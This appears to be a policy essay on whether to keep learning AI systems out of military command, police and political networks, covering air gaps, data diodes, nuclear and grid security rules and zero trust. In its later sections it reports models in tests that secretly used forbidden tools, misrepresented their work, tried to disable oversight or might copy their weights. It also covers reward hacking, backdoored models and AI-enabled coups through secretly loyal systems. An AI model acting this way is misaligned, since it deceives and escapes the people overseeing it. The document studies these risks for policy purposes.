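# Keeping Learning AI Systems Out of Military, Police and Political Communication Networks

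## What it means to keep a learning system out of a network

Armies, police forces and election campaigns depend on networks of computers, radio links and procedures that carry reports up to the people in charge and instructions back down. Over the past decade, software that learns from data has entered many of these networks, and some writers argue that it should not be there. To judge that proposal, a reader has to know which networks it covers, which software it would exclude, and whether that software would be kept out by the lack of a physical connection, a rule about what may run on the machines, or both.

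### Which software

"AI" is a poor word for drawing the line, because people use it for very different kinds of software. Military staffs have had computers to help them decide since the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), the early decision support systems ran on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added more expert knowledge. Later, developers fed such systems large volumes of data and let them find the patterns. A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules people wrote; it may or may not keep learning once it is in use. One example is the phone app that finds every photograph of a dog, since nobody wrote down what a dog looks like. A machine can be highly automatic without learning. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation,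 notes that armies have fielded weapons with limited automatic responses for decades.

In a frozen model, the weights (the internal numbers that training produced) do not change while people use it. A translation app downloaded before a holiday, for example, does not improve with use during the trip. An adaptive system changes in use, through retraining, stored memory or feedback. A junk-mail filter that adjusts slightly each time its owner marks a message as spam is adaptive. A program that continues reinforcement learning while in use is adaptive in a more drastic way, because it makes its own training data by trying things out and seeing what scores well.

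The language models on American classified networks have so far been closer to the translation app. They could read secret documents but not learn from them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, though the Pentagon wants to change that. The distinction between fixed and learning systems is also harder to draw over longer periods. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, a platform for finding and striking targets. Soldiers there noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, told the developers and worked with them on a better version. The whole programme ran on a 90-day cycle of building, testing and feedback, so the model changed over the course of a year, though it was presumably fixed on any given day.

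An AI agent is a model connected to tools, files or accounts so it can act as well as answer. An agent told to move a dentist's appointment opens the calendar, writes to the surgery and changes the entry. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, contrasts agents with the reactive, isolated tools that militaries mostly have now, which leave people to piece the information together. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an American official who could not build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, or give it access to an inbox. At home, the official used a commercial model to do four hours' worth of office work in 20 minutes. The platform's task force had been teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents that July,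 so access seems to have been uneven. An agent can run on a frozen model, since freezing the weights stops the model from changing but doesn't limit which accounts it can reach.

### Two things called air-gapping

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside, so data crosses only by hand. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives the example of two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person carrying a disk from one to the other. Segmentation divides a connected network into zones and controls the crossings between them. It is weaker than an air gap because an intruder who takes over one zone still has a guarded path to the next. Defence networks guard such crossings with equipment such as data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and cross-domain solutions, which inspect whatever passes between secrecy levels.

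Vendors and official glossaries both use "air gap" for more than physical separation. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps beside the physical kind, though it describes them as less secure. The *logical perimeter* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the air gap as the place where an appropriate authority reliably reviews a system's output before it reaches anyone else. An officer who checks a chatbot's draft before forwarding it would be an air gap in that sense, even if the chatbot were still physically connected to the network.

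For military AI, the more serious confusion is between whether a network is connected to the outside and whether a learning system runs inside it. Each question can be answered yes or no, which gives four cases. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, uses "air-gapped AI" for models that run on isolated networks. Air-gapping a command post *from* AI sounds nearly the same but would mean keeping AI out of it.

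| | No learning system inside | Learning system inside |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated from the outside | CRONOS, NATO's secret-level network, in the late 1990s: e-mail and office software, with no link to any US network | EdgeRunner OS, which the US Navy has cleared for secret data: the model runs on the device or a local server |
| Connected to the outside | MILNET, the Pentagon's unclassified network, in the 1980s: gateways relayed e-mail to and from the research network ARPANET | GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform of commercial models for unclassified work |

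The two examples without AI are old. Finding current Pentagon networks to fill those cells would be harder because, as Vincent reports, the Pentagon now uses commercial models in both its classified systems and its unclassified tools. MILNET also shows that the word "separate" can easily mislead. Engineers physically split MILNET from ARPANET in 1983, but mail still crossed between them automatically, so there was no air gap by Shirey's definition.

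Among networks with AI, the connected case is the more familiar. ChatGPT joined the tools approved for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing. An isolated network needs a model small enough to carry along. Spider's Web's *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem* (2026) explains that the Navy is interested in EdgeRunner because a ship far from shore cannot count on a link to a distant data centre, especially when an enemy is jamming it. A new competing device from BigBear.ai can handle more highly classified material. According to ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage*, it can run its own models fully air-gapped on material up to top secret. A clearance and a product launch show that such systems exist and are allowed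 to run, but they are weak evidence of how many sailors or analysts use them.

Many military systems with AI fall between the isolated and connected rows. Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which, Fortune (2026) reports, operated the underlying secure platforms and cloud services. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight more suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists Impact Levels 6 and 7 as the levels covered; Level 6 includes secret data. Such networks are closed to the public, but Maven, which runs on them, has many feeds, including commercial satellite images that originate outside any secret network. It is therefore hard to call Maven "air-gapped" if that means data enters only on a disk carried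 by hand.

Isolating a model from outside networks and barring learning systems from a network address different risks. Isolation keeps secrets from leaking to the company that built the model, but it doesn't stop the model from labelling a bus as a missile launcher. Barring learning systems from a connected network leaves that network as open to ordinary hackers as before. A ban needs only an order and no special wiring, but carrying it out can take considerable work once people rely on the software. After falling out with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon decided to remove Claude from its systems. In September, about six months later, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. That work went to other companies' models, so the Pentagon was still using learning systems after excluding one supplier.

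### One message, from sensor to order

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) follows the US military in defining command and control as the authority that a designated commander exercises over assigned forces through people, equipment, communications and procedures. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a simple example from a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. Soldiers looked over satellite images that a program had scanned moments earlier. The program had marked a decommissioned tank as a likely target for them to confirm. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. A learning system could be placed at any of five points along the route from the images to the launcher.

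A learning system could sort images and video at the sensor. Satellites and drones deliver far more pictures than people can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite imagery company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's output. In Maven, computer vision models pick out objects in live video and put a yellow box around them.

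An analyst then checks the label. At this stage, a language model can do the summarising by answering questions about a set of uploaded documents or searching thousands of detections for a pattern over time, such as vehicles that gather at the same place every week.

A commander, or someone acting on the commander's authority, then chooses whether to strike and with what. Software can recommend options. Maven, for example, proposes and ranks aircraft or launchers, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Fixed rules could produce a ranking like that, so a commander who refused learning systems could still have one. Weighing whole courses of action is harder to do with fixed rules. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to put AI agents into military workflows, as one of the clearest examples of language models starting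 to be used in the decision itself.

*Transmitting* the order is mostly a job for ordinary software. But somebody has to decide who may see a message, and models have some use there too. Maven's feature for sharing intelligence with allies sends out releasable material automatically, and its library of disclosure policy runs on a language model.

The last point is *acting*. In Maven, a person orders the strike and then watches its effects through the same sensors. An agent with permission to issue the order would take that person's place. American commanders say this will not happen. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a post in which Admiral Brad Cooper promised that humans will always make the final decision to shoot, while AI cuts the processing from hours or days to seconds.

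People can do all of this without a model, and for a long time they did. They collected the data, sought permission, matched a munition to the target and passed the permission on, all by hand. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, they also copied detections between eight or nine separate systems. Much of the new speed comes in "find and fix", the steps before anyone authorises a strike, according to GZERO Media (2026), which draws on the reporter Katrina Manson.

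Those early steps can do harm even when a human decides later. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* argues that an agent that chooses which sources to query determines what information the commander has to reason with. The agent therefore holds some of the power to decide, often without anyone in the organisation having chosen to give it that power. A simple image sorter has some of the same influence, but less. The commander at Fort Liberty could reject the tank in the yellow box, but could hardly consider an unmarked tank unless a soldier happened to spot it.

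### Three kinds of network and three positions

Command networks, police networks and the channels of political communication are used to give orders, direct force and win public consent, and a corrupted message in any of them can do damage that a later correction cannot undo. They differ greatly in how closed they are. Command networks are closed, with vetted users and dedicated equipment. Police networks are semi-closed. Their records require a login, but emergency calls, tips and camera footage come in from the public, and prosecutors and courts need information from them. Political communication mostly takes place on platforms that anyone can join, and only the systems for registering voters and counting votes resemble a closed network. An air gap therefore makes sense for a command bunker but makes little sense for an election campaign, which has to reach strangers.

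Writers on the question hold one of three positions. The first, exclusion, would keep learning systems out of the network entirely. Eckersley comes close to this for command. He wants machine learning kept out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence roles, but welcomes it in logistics, repairs and defensive cybersecurity. The second, enclosed use, which Viggh and Tsagaratos favour, would run learning systems inside the closed network and cut them off from the outside. The third, use by function, would allow them for some jobs on a network but not others. Anthropic tried to do this by contract when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

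## How defence and critical infrastructure separate their networks

All three positions depend on separating networks, which engineers were doing decades before anyone wanted to run a language model on a protected network. Armies separated their networks mainly to stop secrets from getting out, while power companies and nuclear plants mainly wanted to stop outside commands from getting in, since an outsider who can open a valve is much more dangerous than one who steals a temperature reading. Both groups use much of the same equipment, but often set it up to block traffic in opposite directions.

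### Networks graded by secrecy

The US Defense Department runs separate networks for different levels of classification. NIPRNet carries unclassified work and connects to the internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet carries information up to secret, and JWICS, which the intelligence agencies also use, carries top secret. A staff officer who works at all three levels may have three computers under one desk. Separate networks can still use shared cables. SIPRNet traffic, for example, can cross commercial lines because approved devices encrypt it before it leaves a secure building.

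When the department began renting cloud computing, it needed a scale for what each rented data centre could hold. Its impact levels start at 2, for public and low-risk information. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers data classified up to secret. The department's public cloud security guide stopped at 6, but officials and suppliers generally use "Level 7" for more highly classified work, including top secret. The AI agreements of May 2026 covered Levels 6 and 7, so they allowed commercial models into environments classified roughly as highly as SIPRNet and above. Impact levels reflect the sensitivity of the data and the protection around it, so a learning system needs the same level as a spreadsheet containing the same data.

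People still have to move files between these networks, and a device called a cross-domain solution checks them. Suppose an officer on the secret network wants to send an unclassified supply list to a port that has only unclassified computers. The device first checks that the file's structure matches its label, for example that a file labelled as a PDF really is one. Many devices then take the file apart and rebuild it from permitted pieces, which removes macros, hidden layers and traces of earlier drafts. A content filter searches what remains for secrecy markings, listed words and malicious code. Because this file is going to a less secret network, a person with the authority to release it may also have to read it. The device then passes on the rebuilt copy and records who sent it. When a file moves to a more secret network, the checks focus more on malicious code and less on leaks. The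 automatic checks can take seconds, so most of the delay comes from waiting for a person to read the file.

ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre, rates cross-domain solutions and data diodes above standard network gateways, provided they are properly designed, configured and maintained. It tells operators to get specialist advice before using either.

### A line that carries data one way

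A firewall filters traffic in software, so a wrong setting or a flaw in its code can open it in both directions. A data diode removes the return path. In a common design, an optical fibre connects a sending box that has a laser but no light sensor to a receiving box that has a light sensor but no laser. An intruder who takes over the receiving box still cannot send data back through the fibre, because the box has no laser.

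A diode blocks the replies that most communication between computers needs. When a laptop downloads a file, the two machines first exchange a handshake. The receiver then confirms what has arrived, so the sender can resend anything that went missing. Engineers get around the missing replies by placing a go-between computer on each side of the diode. The one on the sending side supplies the expected replies, then sends the data across without confirmation, often with spare data that lets the far side repair small errors. But if the far side has lost power, the sender may keep sending data that nothing receives. ASD's ACSC gives dropped handshakes as an example of how a badly deployed diode can damage operations.

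A diode's direction determines what a learning system on either side of it can do. A secret network typically uses diodes that point inward, so a model there can receive new satellite pictures but cannot send anything back along the same line. A power plant points its diodes outward, so software in the plant's offices or a supplier's cloud can study a pump's readings but has no line for sending the pump a stop command.

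### Nuclear plants

*Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (10 CFR 73.54) gave US nuclear plant operators until 23 November 2009 to submit a cybersecurity plan. Operators must provide "high assurance" that they have protected the computers used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with any support system whose failure would harm those functions. The rule does not mention diodes or air gaps. Operators propose how to meet its goal, and the regulator must approve their plans.

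The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described one acceptable approach to cyber security at nuclear plants in Regulatory Guide 5.71, first published as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010) and revised as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023). The guide is advisory, and plants may propose other methods. The draft of the revision, the NRC's *RG 5.71*, sets out five concentric levels, with safety and security systems in Level 4, the most protected. Data may flow only outward, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The NRC prefers that plants enforce this in hardware, with the transmitter on the more secure side and the receiver on the less secure one. By default, a lower level may not initiate communication with a higher one, and any exception needs a written justification and a risk analysis.

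According to the same draft, a diode does not protect against a part that arrived already compromised, an infected memory stick, a stray wireless device or a person at the keyboard, so the NRC does not accept a diode alone as adequate protection. It lists air-gapped systems among the *indirectly connected* ones, because people carry data to them by hand. A laptop that a technician plugs into a controller twice a year can need protection as a critical asset in its own right. Under the draft, plants should guard standalone machines as diligently as networked ones.

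Newer reactors may get a looser standard. The eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* applies to plants that are licensed under the newer Part 53 rules and whose operators choose to use it. It requires "reasonable" assurance and scales protection to the harm an attack could do, such as a radiation release above set dose limits. The NRC was still revising the companion guide in June 2026, when it released *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5103* (2026) for comment.

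### The grid and the factory floor

Electricity companies rely more on segmentation than on air gaps because a grid has to coordinate plants and substations hundreds of miles apart. In North America they follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which are mandatory for the high-voltage grid. One of these, CIP-005, requires a utility to set up an electronic security perimeter around its more important networked control systems. Outside traffic has to enter through identified access points, and the utility must refuse any traffic it has no recorded reason to allow. An engineer who logs in from home must first go through an intermediate computer and verify their identity with more than a password. A utility can comply with the standard while staying continuously connected to other companies.

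Factories, water works and many power plants use IEC 62443, an international family of standards that divides networks into zones, which group equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are controlled links between zones. In a bottling plant, the filling machines might form one zone and the sales office another, with a conduit that carries only the day's bottle count. The owner gives each zone a target security level from 1 to 4 based on the threat it should withstand, from a careless employee at Level 1 to a well-funded specialist team at Level 4. Waterfall Security's *Cybersecurity in Power Generation* (2024), a guide from a company that sells one-way gateways, counts ten public documents in the family. The one on system requirements and security levels dates from 2013.

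A government and industry task force, SEI ETF (2024), drew up a reference design for the US electricity sector with six levels in four zones. Field equipment such as switches and sensors sits at the bottom, with layers of control above it. The task force also made versions for substations, power stations, distributed generation and control centres. Owners can use these designs to work out where a given program belongs, and security agencies have approached AI in the same way.

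### Where the agencies would put AI

On 3 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance uses the Purdue model, an older way of arranging industrial networks in layers, from the physical equipment at the bottom to the head office at the top.

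| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Readings that train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot odd readings or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Models that warn of early equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
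| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows; threat detection on combined data |

CISA and its partners write that small models that predict one thing "typically" go near the machinery, while language models typically go in the office, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies do not forbid other arrangements. They come closest to a prohibition when they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can invent plausible falsehoods. Even that is advice, since the whole document is voluntary. Several companies that sell industrial security products, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it.

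The agencies want data pushed out of the plant to wherever the AI runs, with no permanent connection back in. An operator reads the model's recommendation and decides whether to act on it. Where a model does control equipment, the agencies recommend limits that bring a person in before a problem spreads, and a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. They also worry that operators who rely on a model may lose the skill to run the equipment without it, so they suggest training operators to check its output against other sensors or what they can see and hear themselves.

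Two parts of this advice will be hard to follow in an isolated plant. First, suppliers now build AI into some industrial devices, and CISA notes that a few of these may need an internet connection to work. A plant could acquire a learning system just by replacing a worn-out controller, without anyone deciding to install one. The guidance therefore tells buyers to demand details of any AI in a product and the ability to switch it off. Second, a model becomes less accurate when the plant changes in ways its training data did not cover. The agencies recommend refining it continuously with new data, but each update then has to be brought into the isolated network.

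### Running with the cables unplugged

A separate programme, CI Fortify, concerns how long a utility could operate with no outside network connections. Australia acted first. *CI Fortify* (2025), published by ASD's ACSC, encouraged operators to prepare to cut vital systems off from the internet and every other network for three months while keeping critical services running. Operators should also be able to rebuild those systems quickly.

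CISA launched an American version in May 2026 for sectors including water, energy, transport and communications. Its planning period is vaguer, from weeks to months, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that operators should assume they cannot trust their phone lines, internet service or suppliers, and that attackers are already inside the control network. Cybersecurity Dive adds that CISA wants equipment makers to remove obstacles to isolation, and that it had begun pilot assessments at volunteer companies. Few operators can have completed an assessment yet, so the programme shows that governments want utilities to be able to isolate their networks, but is weaker evidence that they can.

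Under the July 2026 isolation guide from ASD's ACSC, which CISA co-published, an operator first lists the customers who most need its service, such as a military base, and the smallest set of systems that can deliver it. The operator then maps every connection into those systems, including the emergency line for a supplier's technicians. Some dependencies are easy to miss. A control room may use the head office's servers to check passwords or tell the time, so cutting that connection could lock out the staff who keep the service running.

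The guide uses a fictional power transmission company to show how an operator can isolate its systems in stages. The company first blocks staff who connect from home, then those who connect from its offices. Next it cuts the links between its business and control networks, then the less important links to other utilities. Finally, it isolates the vital systems completely. ASD's ACSC wants operators to decide in advance what would trigger each step and to rehearse with all vital systems at once, since a partial test can miss a dependency. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a notice from the US water sector's security network, repeats the guide's advice to keep a paper copy of the plan.

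The isolation guide has clear consequences for AI, though it does not discuss them. An operator that cuts its links loses access to any maintenance model in a supplier's cloud. A local copy keeps running, but it can be repaired only if somebody brings the fixes in. Either way, a company that aims to operate in isolation for three months has to know how to run without the model, if only because it might fail in the second week. CI Fortify is therefore compatible with enclosed use, but it rules out learning systems that are hosted elsewhere and that the service cannot run without.

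### One update, carried in by hand

The following example shows how long each step of a model update can take. CISA's AI guidance includes a fictional model that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead. Suppose an isolated nuclear plant runs such a model on a generator that falls under the cybersecurity rule. The plant has replaced some sensors, the forecasts have become less reliable, and the supplier has trained a better version. The rules set no timetable for most of the update steps, so the times are rough estimates unless a source gives them.

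The supplier sends the new file with a digital signature and a list of its software components. Checking the signature takes minutes and proves who sent the file. Reading the component list and asking about anything unfamiliar might take a day or two.

Under 10 CFR 73.54, a nuclear power plant has to evaluate a change to a protected system before making it. For an AI model, engineers ask what it connects to, what happens if it gives a wrong answer and whether the change gives attackers a new way in. Evaluating a like-for-like replacement could take a few days, and a model with new inputs could take weeks.

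Then the plant tests the model away from the real equipment. CISA and its partners advise starting on a test system and moving to more realistic equipment later. Replaying last year's sensor readings might take an afternoon. The plant may also want to check the new version's forecasts against live readings while the old version stays in use. That trial needs at least 30 days because each forecast extends 30 days ahead.

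A technician copies the file to a clean drive and scans it on a dedicated machine, a step that security staff call a "sheep dip". A maintenance model may be small enough to copy in seconds, but a language model of 100 gigabytes would take about 17 minutes at 100 megabytes a second, and as long again to copy off the drive. The scan might add an hour or so. ASD's ACSC warns that the scanning machine may miss its own updates during a long isolation. The scanner also looks only for malicious code, so it can pass a badly trained model whose file contains none.

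Finally, someone carries the drive inside, checks that the file has not changed on the way, and installs it in the next maintenance slot, which may be a day or a month away. They keep the old version in case the new one does not work properly.

The whole process could easily take six weeks to two months, and the air gap accounts for perhaps a day of it. A careful plant with a permanent internet connection would need nearly as long, because most of the time goes on evaluation and testing. When an update is urgent, however, an operator with a connection can skip the trial and push a repair in minutes, at some risk, while an isolated site still needs a person, a drive and a scan. A two-month process would fit inside the 90-day cycle on which the 18th Airborne Corps improved Maven, but it would be of little use to a unit that needed an update within days because its enemy had repainted its trucks.

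### Zero trust

Someone who gets past the barrier around a network may find few obstacles inside. Zero trust, the alternative design, assumes that an intruder is already inside, so it does not trust anyone just for being on the right network. Each time a corporal on a secret network opens a file, such as a fuel report, the system checks who she is, whether her computer meets security requirements and whether her job requires that file.

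The Pentagon adopted this approach in a November 2022 strategy, in which it told its components to reach a "target level" of zero trust by the end of fiscal year 2027, on 30 September 2027. The strategy adds checks within the department's networks but keeps SIPRNet separate from the unclassified network and both closed to the public, so in practice the department is pursuing both zero trust and network separation.

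Zero trust can still conflict with CI Fortify. Zero trust needs a working service to confirm identities at every request, while CI Fortify tells operators to remove outside services that they would lose if a cable were cut. A ship or an isolated substation can follow both only if it runs and maintains its own identity service locally.

Unlike a perimeter defence, zero trust can give an AI agent its own identity and permissions, so that it can read the maintenance log but not write to the controller. CISA and its partners recommend part of this approach when they tell operators to log an AI system's actions under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. These checks don't establish whether a permitted request is sensible, so an agent allowed to order spare parts could order ten thousand unneeded gaskets and pass every check.

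### Rules older than the software

Of these rules, only the December 2025 guidance deals with learning systems directly, and it is voluntary. The federal nuclear rule, issued in 2009 and amended in 2015, does not mention AI, and neither does the newer Part 53 alternative. The CIP perimeter and the zones of IEC 62443 apply to a model much as they do to any other program on the same machine. Standards bodies have begun to write technical standards for AI security, but CISA and its partners observe that these mostly suit office computing and that industrial settings lack their own.

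The older rules still work fairly well for a frozen model. Installing or replacing one changes the system, and an operator can evaluate each change in advance, as 10 CFR 73.54 requires. The rules fit an adaptive system less well. If a model adjusts itself every night using the day's readings, it is unclear which adjustments count as modifications, and no engineer could evaluate each one before it took effect. A cautious operator could solve this by freezing the model and treating each retrained version as a new installation, which would take the weeks described above.

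None of these rules excludes learning systems as a class. A plant manager or general who wanted such a ban would have to write it separately, then check replacement controllers for built-in AI.

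## The case for excluding learning systems

Writers have been supplying parts of the argument for a ban on learning systems since at least 2018. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. An enemy can fool or corrupt a learning system, and engineers cannot reliably prevent it.
2. A learning system with access to a network can do harm from inside, and nobody can yet vet its motives.
3. Soldiers and officials who might refuse an order limit what a leader can do by force. Machines that take over their work remove that limit.
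4. When a network directs force, some failures are impossible to reverse.
5. Disconnecting the network from the outside leaves these dangers in place, because the learning system is already inside.
6. Testing, monitoring and rules of use will not make the dangers small enough to accept.

Therefore, the people who run such networks should keep learning systems out of them, even if the networks have no outside connection.

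Most of the researchers whose work supports the other premises do not accept the sixth. They recommend safeguards, and a reader convinced by their warnings can reasonably go no further than that.

### Easy to fool and hard to predict

Eckersley published his paper in August 2018, two months after Google executives said the company would leave Project Maven once its contract ended. Thousands of Google employees had protested against the work. Eckersley wrote mainly for military planners, though, and most of his objections are technical.

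He warned that an enemy can fool the software. Certain markings on an object can make an image classifier mislabel it, often without a person noticing anything odd. In one demonstration, a classifier labeled a specially marked turtle as a rifle. The attack is easiest for someone who can inspect the model, but it also works fairly well without that access. An attacker can also slip bad examples into the training data. Even without an enemy, classifiers behaved unpredictably when shown something missing from their training data, and their estimates of their own certainty were poor.

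These weaknesses matter in a command network because the enemy controls much of what the network's sensors record. Eckersley therefore advised armies to avoid machine learning wherever an adversary can feed it input, either directly or by a route that planners can foresee. An air gap does little to prevent such input, because a photograph of a disguised truck enters a secret network by the same approved path as any other photograph.

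He also thought that attackers had the advantage in cybersecurity, so any military AI would run on insecure machines. If a weapon's operators are far away, they may take longer to notice that an enemy controls it. Weapons that share code also share its flaws, so an intruder who can seize one artillery piece with automated targeting may be able to seize them all.

Reinforcement learning worried Eckersley because programs that learn from their own actions often score well in ways their designers never wanted. One program was supposed to finish a speedboat race, but drove in loops collecting bonus points. Another, in a Road Runner game, killed its own character to stay on the first level, where it could score more. Eckersley wanted no such system in military use until researchers had made significant breakthroughs, because a battlefield, unlike Go, has no settled rules.

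He considered accidental war the greatest danger. Automated systems on opposing sides could react to each other in ways nobody could model, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of 2010. Markets can usually recover from such a failure, but an army may not be able to undo an automated strike. He wanted rival militaries to agree on limits to automation. Until they did, he advised against automating command, even when a person makes the choice but an algorithm's recommendation shapes it. Taken literally, this advice would rule out Maven's ranked list of aircraft and launchers, even if fixed rules produced the ranking.

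Mistakes are less likely to be catastrophic in the uses he would allow, which also include designing equipment. Defensive cybersecurity fits awkwardly among these uses because software that looks for intruders has to read input written by adversaries, which is the exposure he told armies to avoid. He seems to have thought the risk worth taking because he regarded secure computers as a precondition for many other military uses of AI.

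Some of his technical claims have held up better than others. His warning that models can be fooled and corrupted still stands. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) lists documented attacks, including hidden triggers planted in a model (neural trojans) and inputs designed to exhaust its computing power. The list does not show how often these attacks would work against a fielded military system, but it suggests that nobody has solved the problem. His concern about hacking applies even more to agents, which can act on what they read. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that agents give adversaries new openings when they have sensitive data, untrusted input and the power to act outside their own system. It adds that classified settings may reduce these risks without removing them.

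His claims about reinforcement learning have held up least well. In 2018 its best-known successes were in games. Developers now routinely use it to train language models, which they then freeze for use, and the Pentagon runs commercial language models on classified networks. The claim that systems trained this way are generally unfit for complex work is no longer plausible, though they can still pursue a score in unwanted ways. Researchers have since begun to test his warning about escalation by putting language models in simulated crises.

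Eckersley wanted machine learning kept out of most command roles "in the near future, and perhaps beyond that too", so his argument is for exclusion until the technology improves. The case for a permanent ban would have to rest on a problem that better engineering could not fix.

### The model as an insider

A model could misuse the access its owners gave it even if no outsider has fooled or hacked it. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, compare such a model with a trusted employee. They start from the US government's definition of insider risk as the risk that someone with authorised access will use it, intentionally or not, in a way that harms national security.

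Many military models already have this access. Pistillo and colleagues point to the models on classified networks and to GenAI.mil, which has reached more than 1.3 million users. The agents that staff build on GenAI.mil may work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data.

The researchers match models' behaviour in laboratory tests with recognised kinds of insider damage to show that models could also do this harm. In some tests, models reported information without telling their users, which would be a leak if the information were classified. Tampering with a task could count as sabotage. The human parallel is Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco administrative control of parts of its own network. If a model copied its own weights to another machine, that might count as theft. Models in tests have also secretly used forbidden tools, misrepresented what they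 had done and tried to disable the systems overseeing them. These results lend some support to Eckersley's worry that software agents might not let their owners switch them off.

Researchers designed many of these tests to provoke bad behaviour, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently in real use, but nobody can be sure beforehand. Investigators who vet a person for a clearance look for debts, foreign ties and past dishonesty, because these have led people to betray secrets. A model has no debts or relatives abroad, and although its developers can test it, it may pass and still act differently in a situation the tests left out. Researchers have also not solved the problem of making a model's goals match its developers' intentions.

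American insider programmes mostly define an insider as a person, so they may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues therefore think that a model may currently pose a higher risk than a human with the same access.

Even a model with no bad goals can help an intruder. Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025), by a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, describes how Chinese hacking campaigns such as Volt Typhoon have used stolen logins. The former official warns that the same technique could give hackers access to AI systems already inside a network. If a hacker logs in as a logistics officer, a model that follows its user's instructions may search the files for the hacker as readily as for the officer.

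Still, Pistillo and colleagues assume that models will stay inside the network, and they do not propose excluding them. They want the government to test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously and add controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past both. They would also define in advance which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access. Three of the four researchers are from Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour and so has an interest in the testing recommendation. These measures resemble how agencies treat staff with security clearances.

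### Orders that people can refuse

A model that follows every instruction could still be dangerous if the wrong person gives the instructions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to carry out their orders and civil servants to run their offices, any of whom may refuse.

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson explains why refusal matters so much in a coup. He draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and so back whoever they expect to win. Plotters try to create that expectation. They may seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or gather the generals in a room, declare that everyone has agreed and wait to see if anyone objects. A tenth of an army can succeed this way if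 the rest do not know what their comrades think. In an established democracy, soldiers expect one another to uphold the constitution, so plotters struggle to find even that tenth.

According to Forethought, AI could change this in three ways. A leader could replace staff with systems that obey only that leader. Someone could build systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass security tests and later turn on the government. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack. Davidson argues that secretly loyal machines could be enough for a coup even if they made up only a tenth of a military's systems, provided the others did nothing during the confusion.

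In one of Forethought's scenarios, which doesn't require robot soldiers, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support in the military. This is the most relevant scenario for a command staff, because the hacked adviser serves the same purpose as Singh's captured radio station and can also answer questions.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that various commanders refused orders during the crisis, and that this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The refusals were only part of what stopped the decree, since lawmakers voted against it within hours, but a few hours of hesitation can be decisive when a parliament is trying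 to meet.

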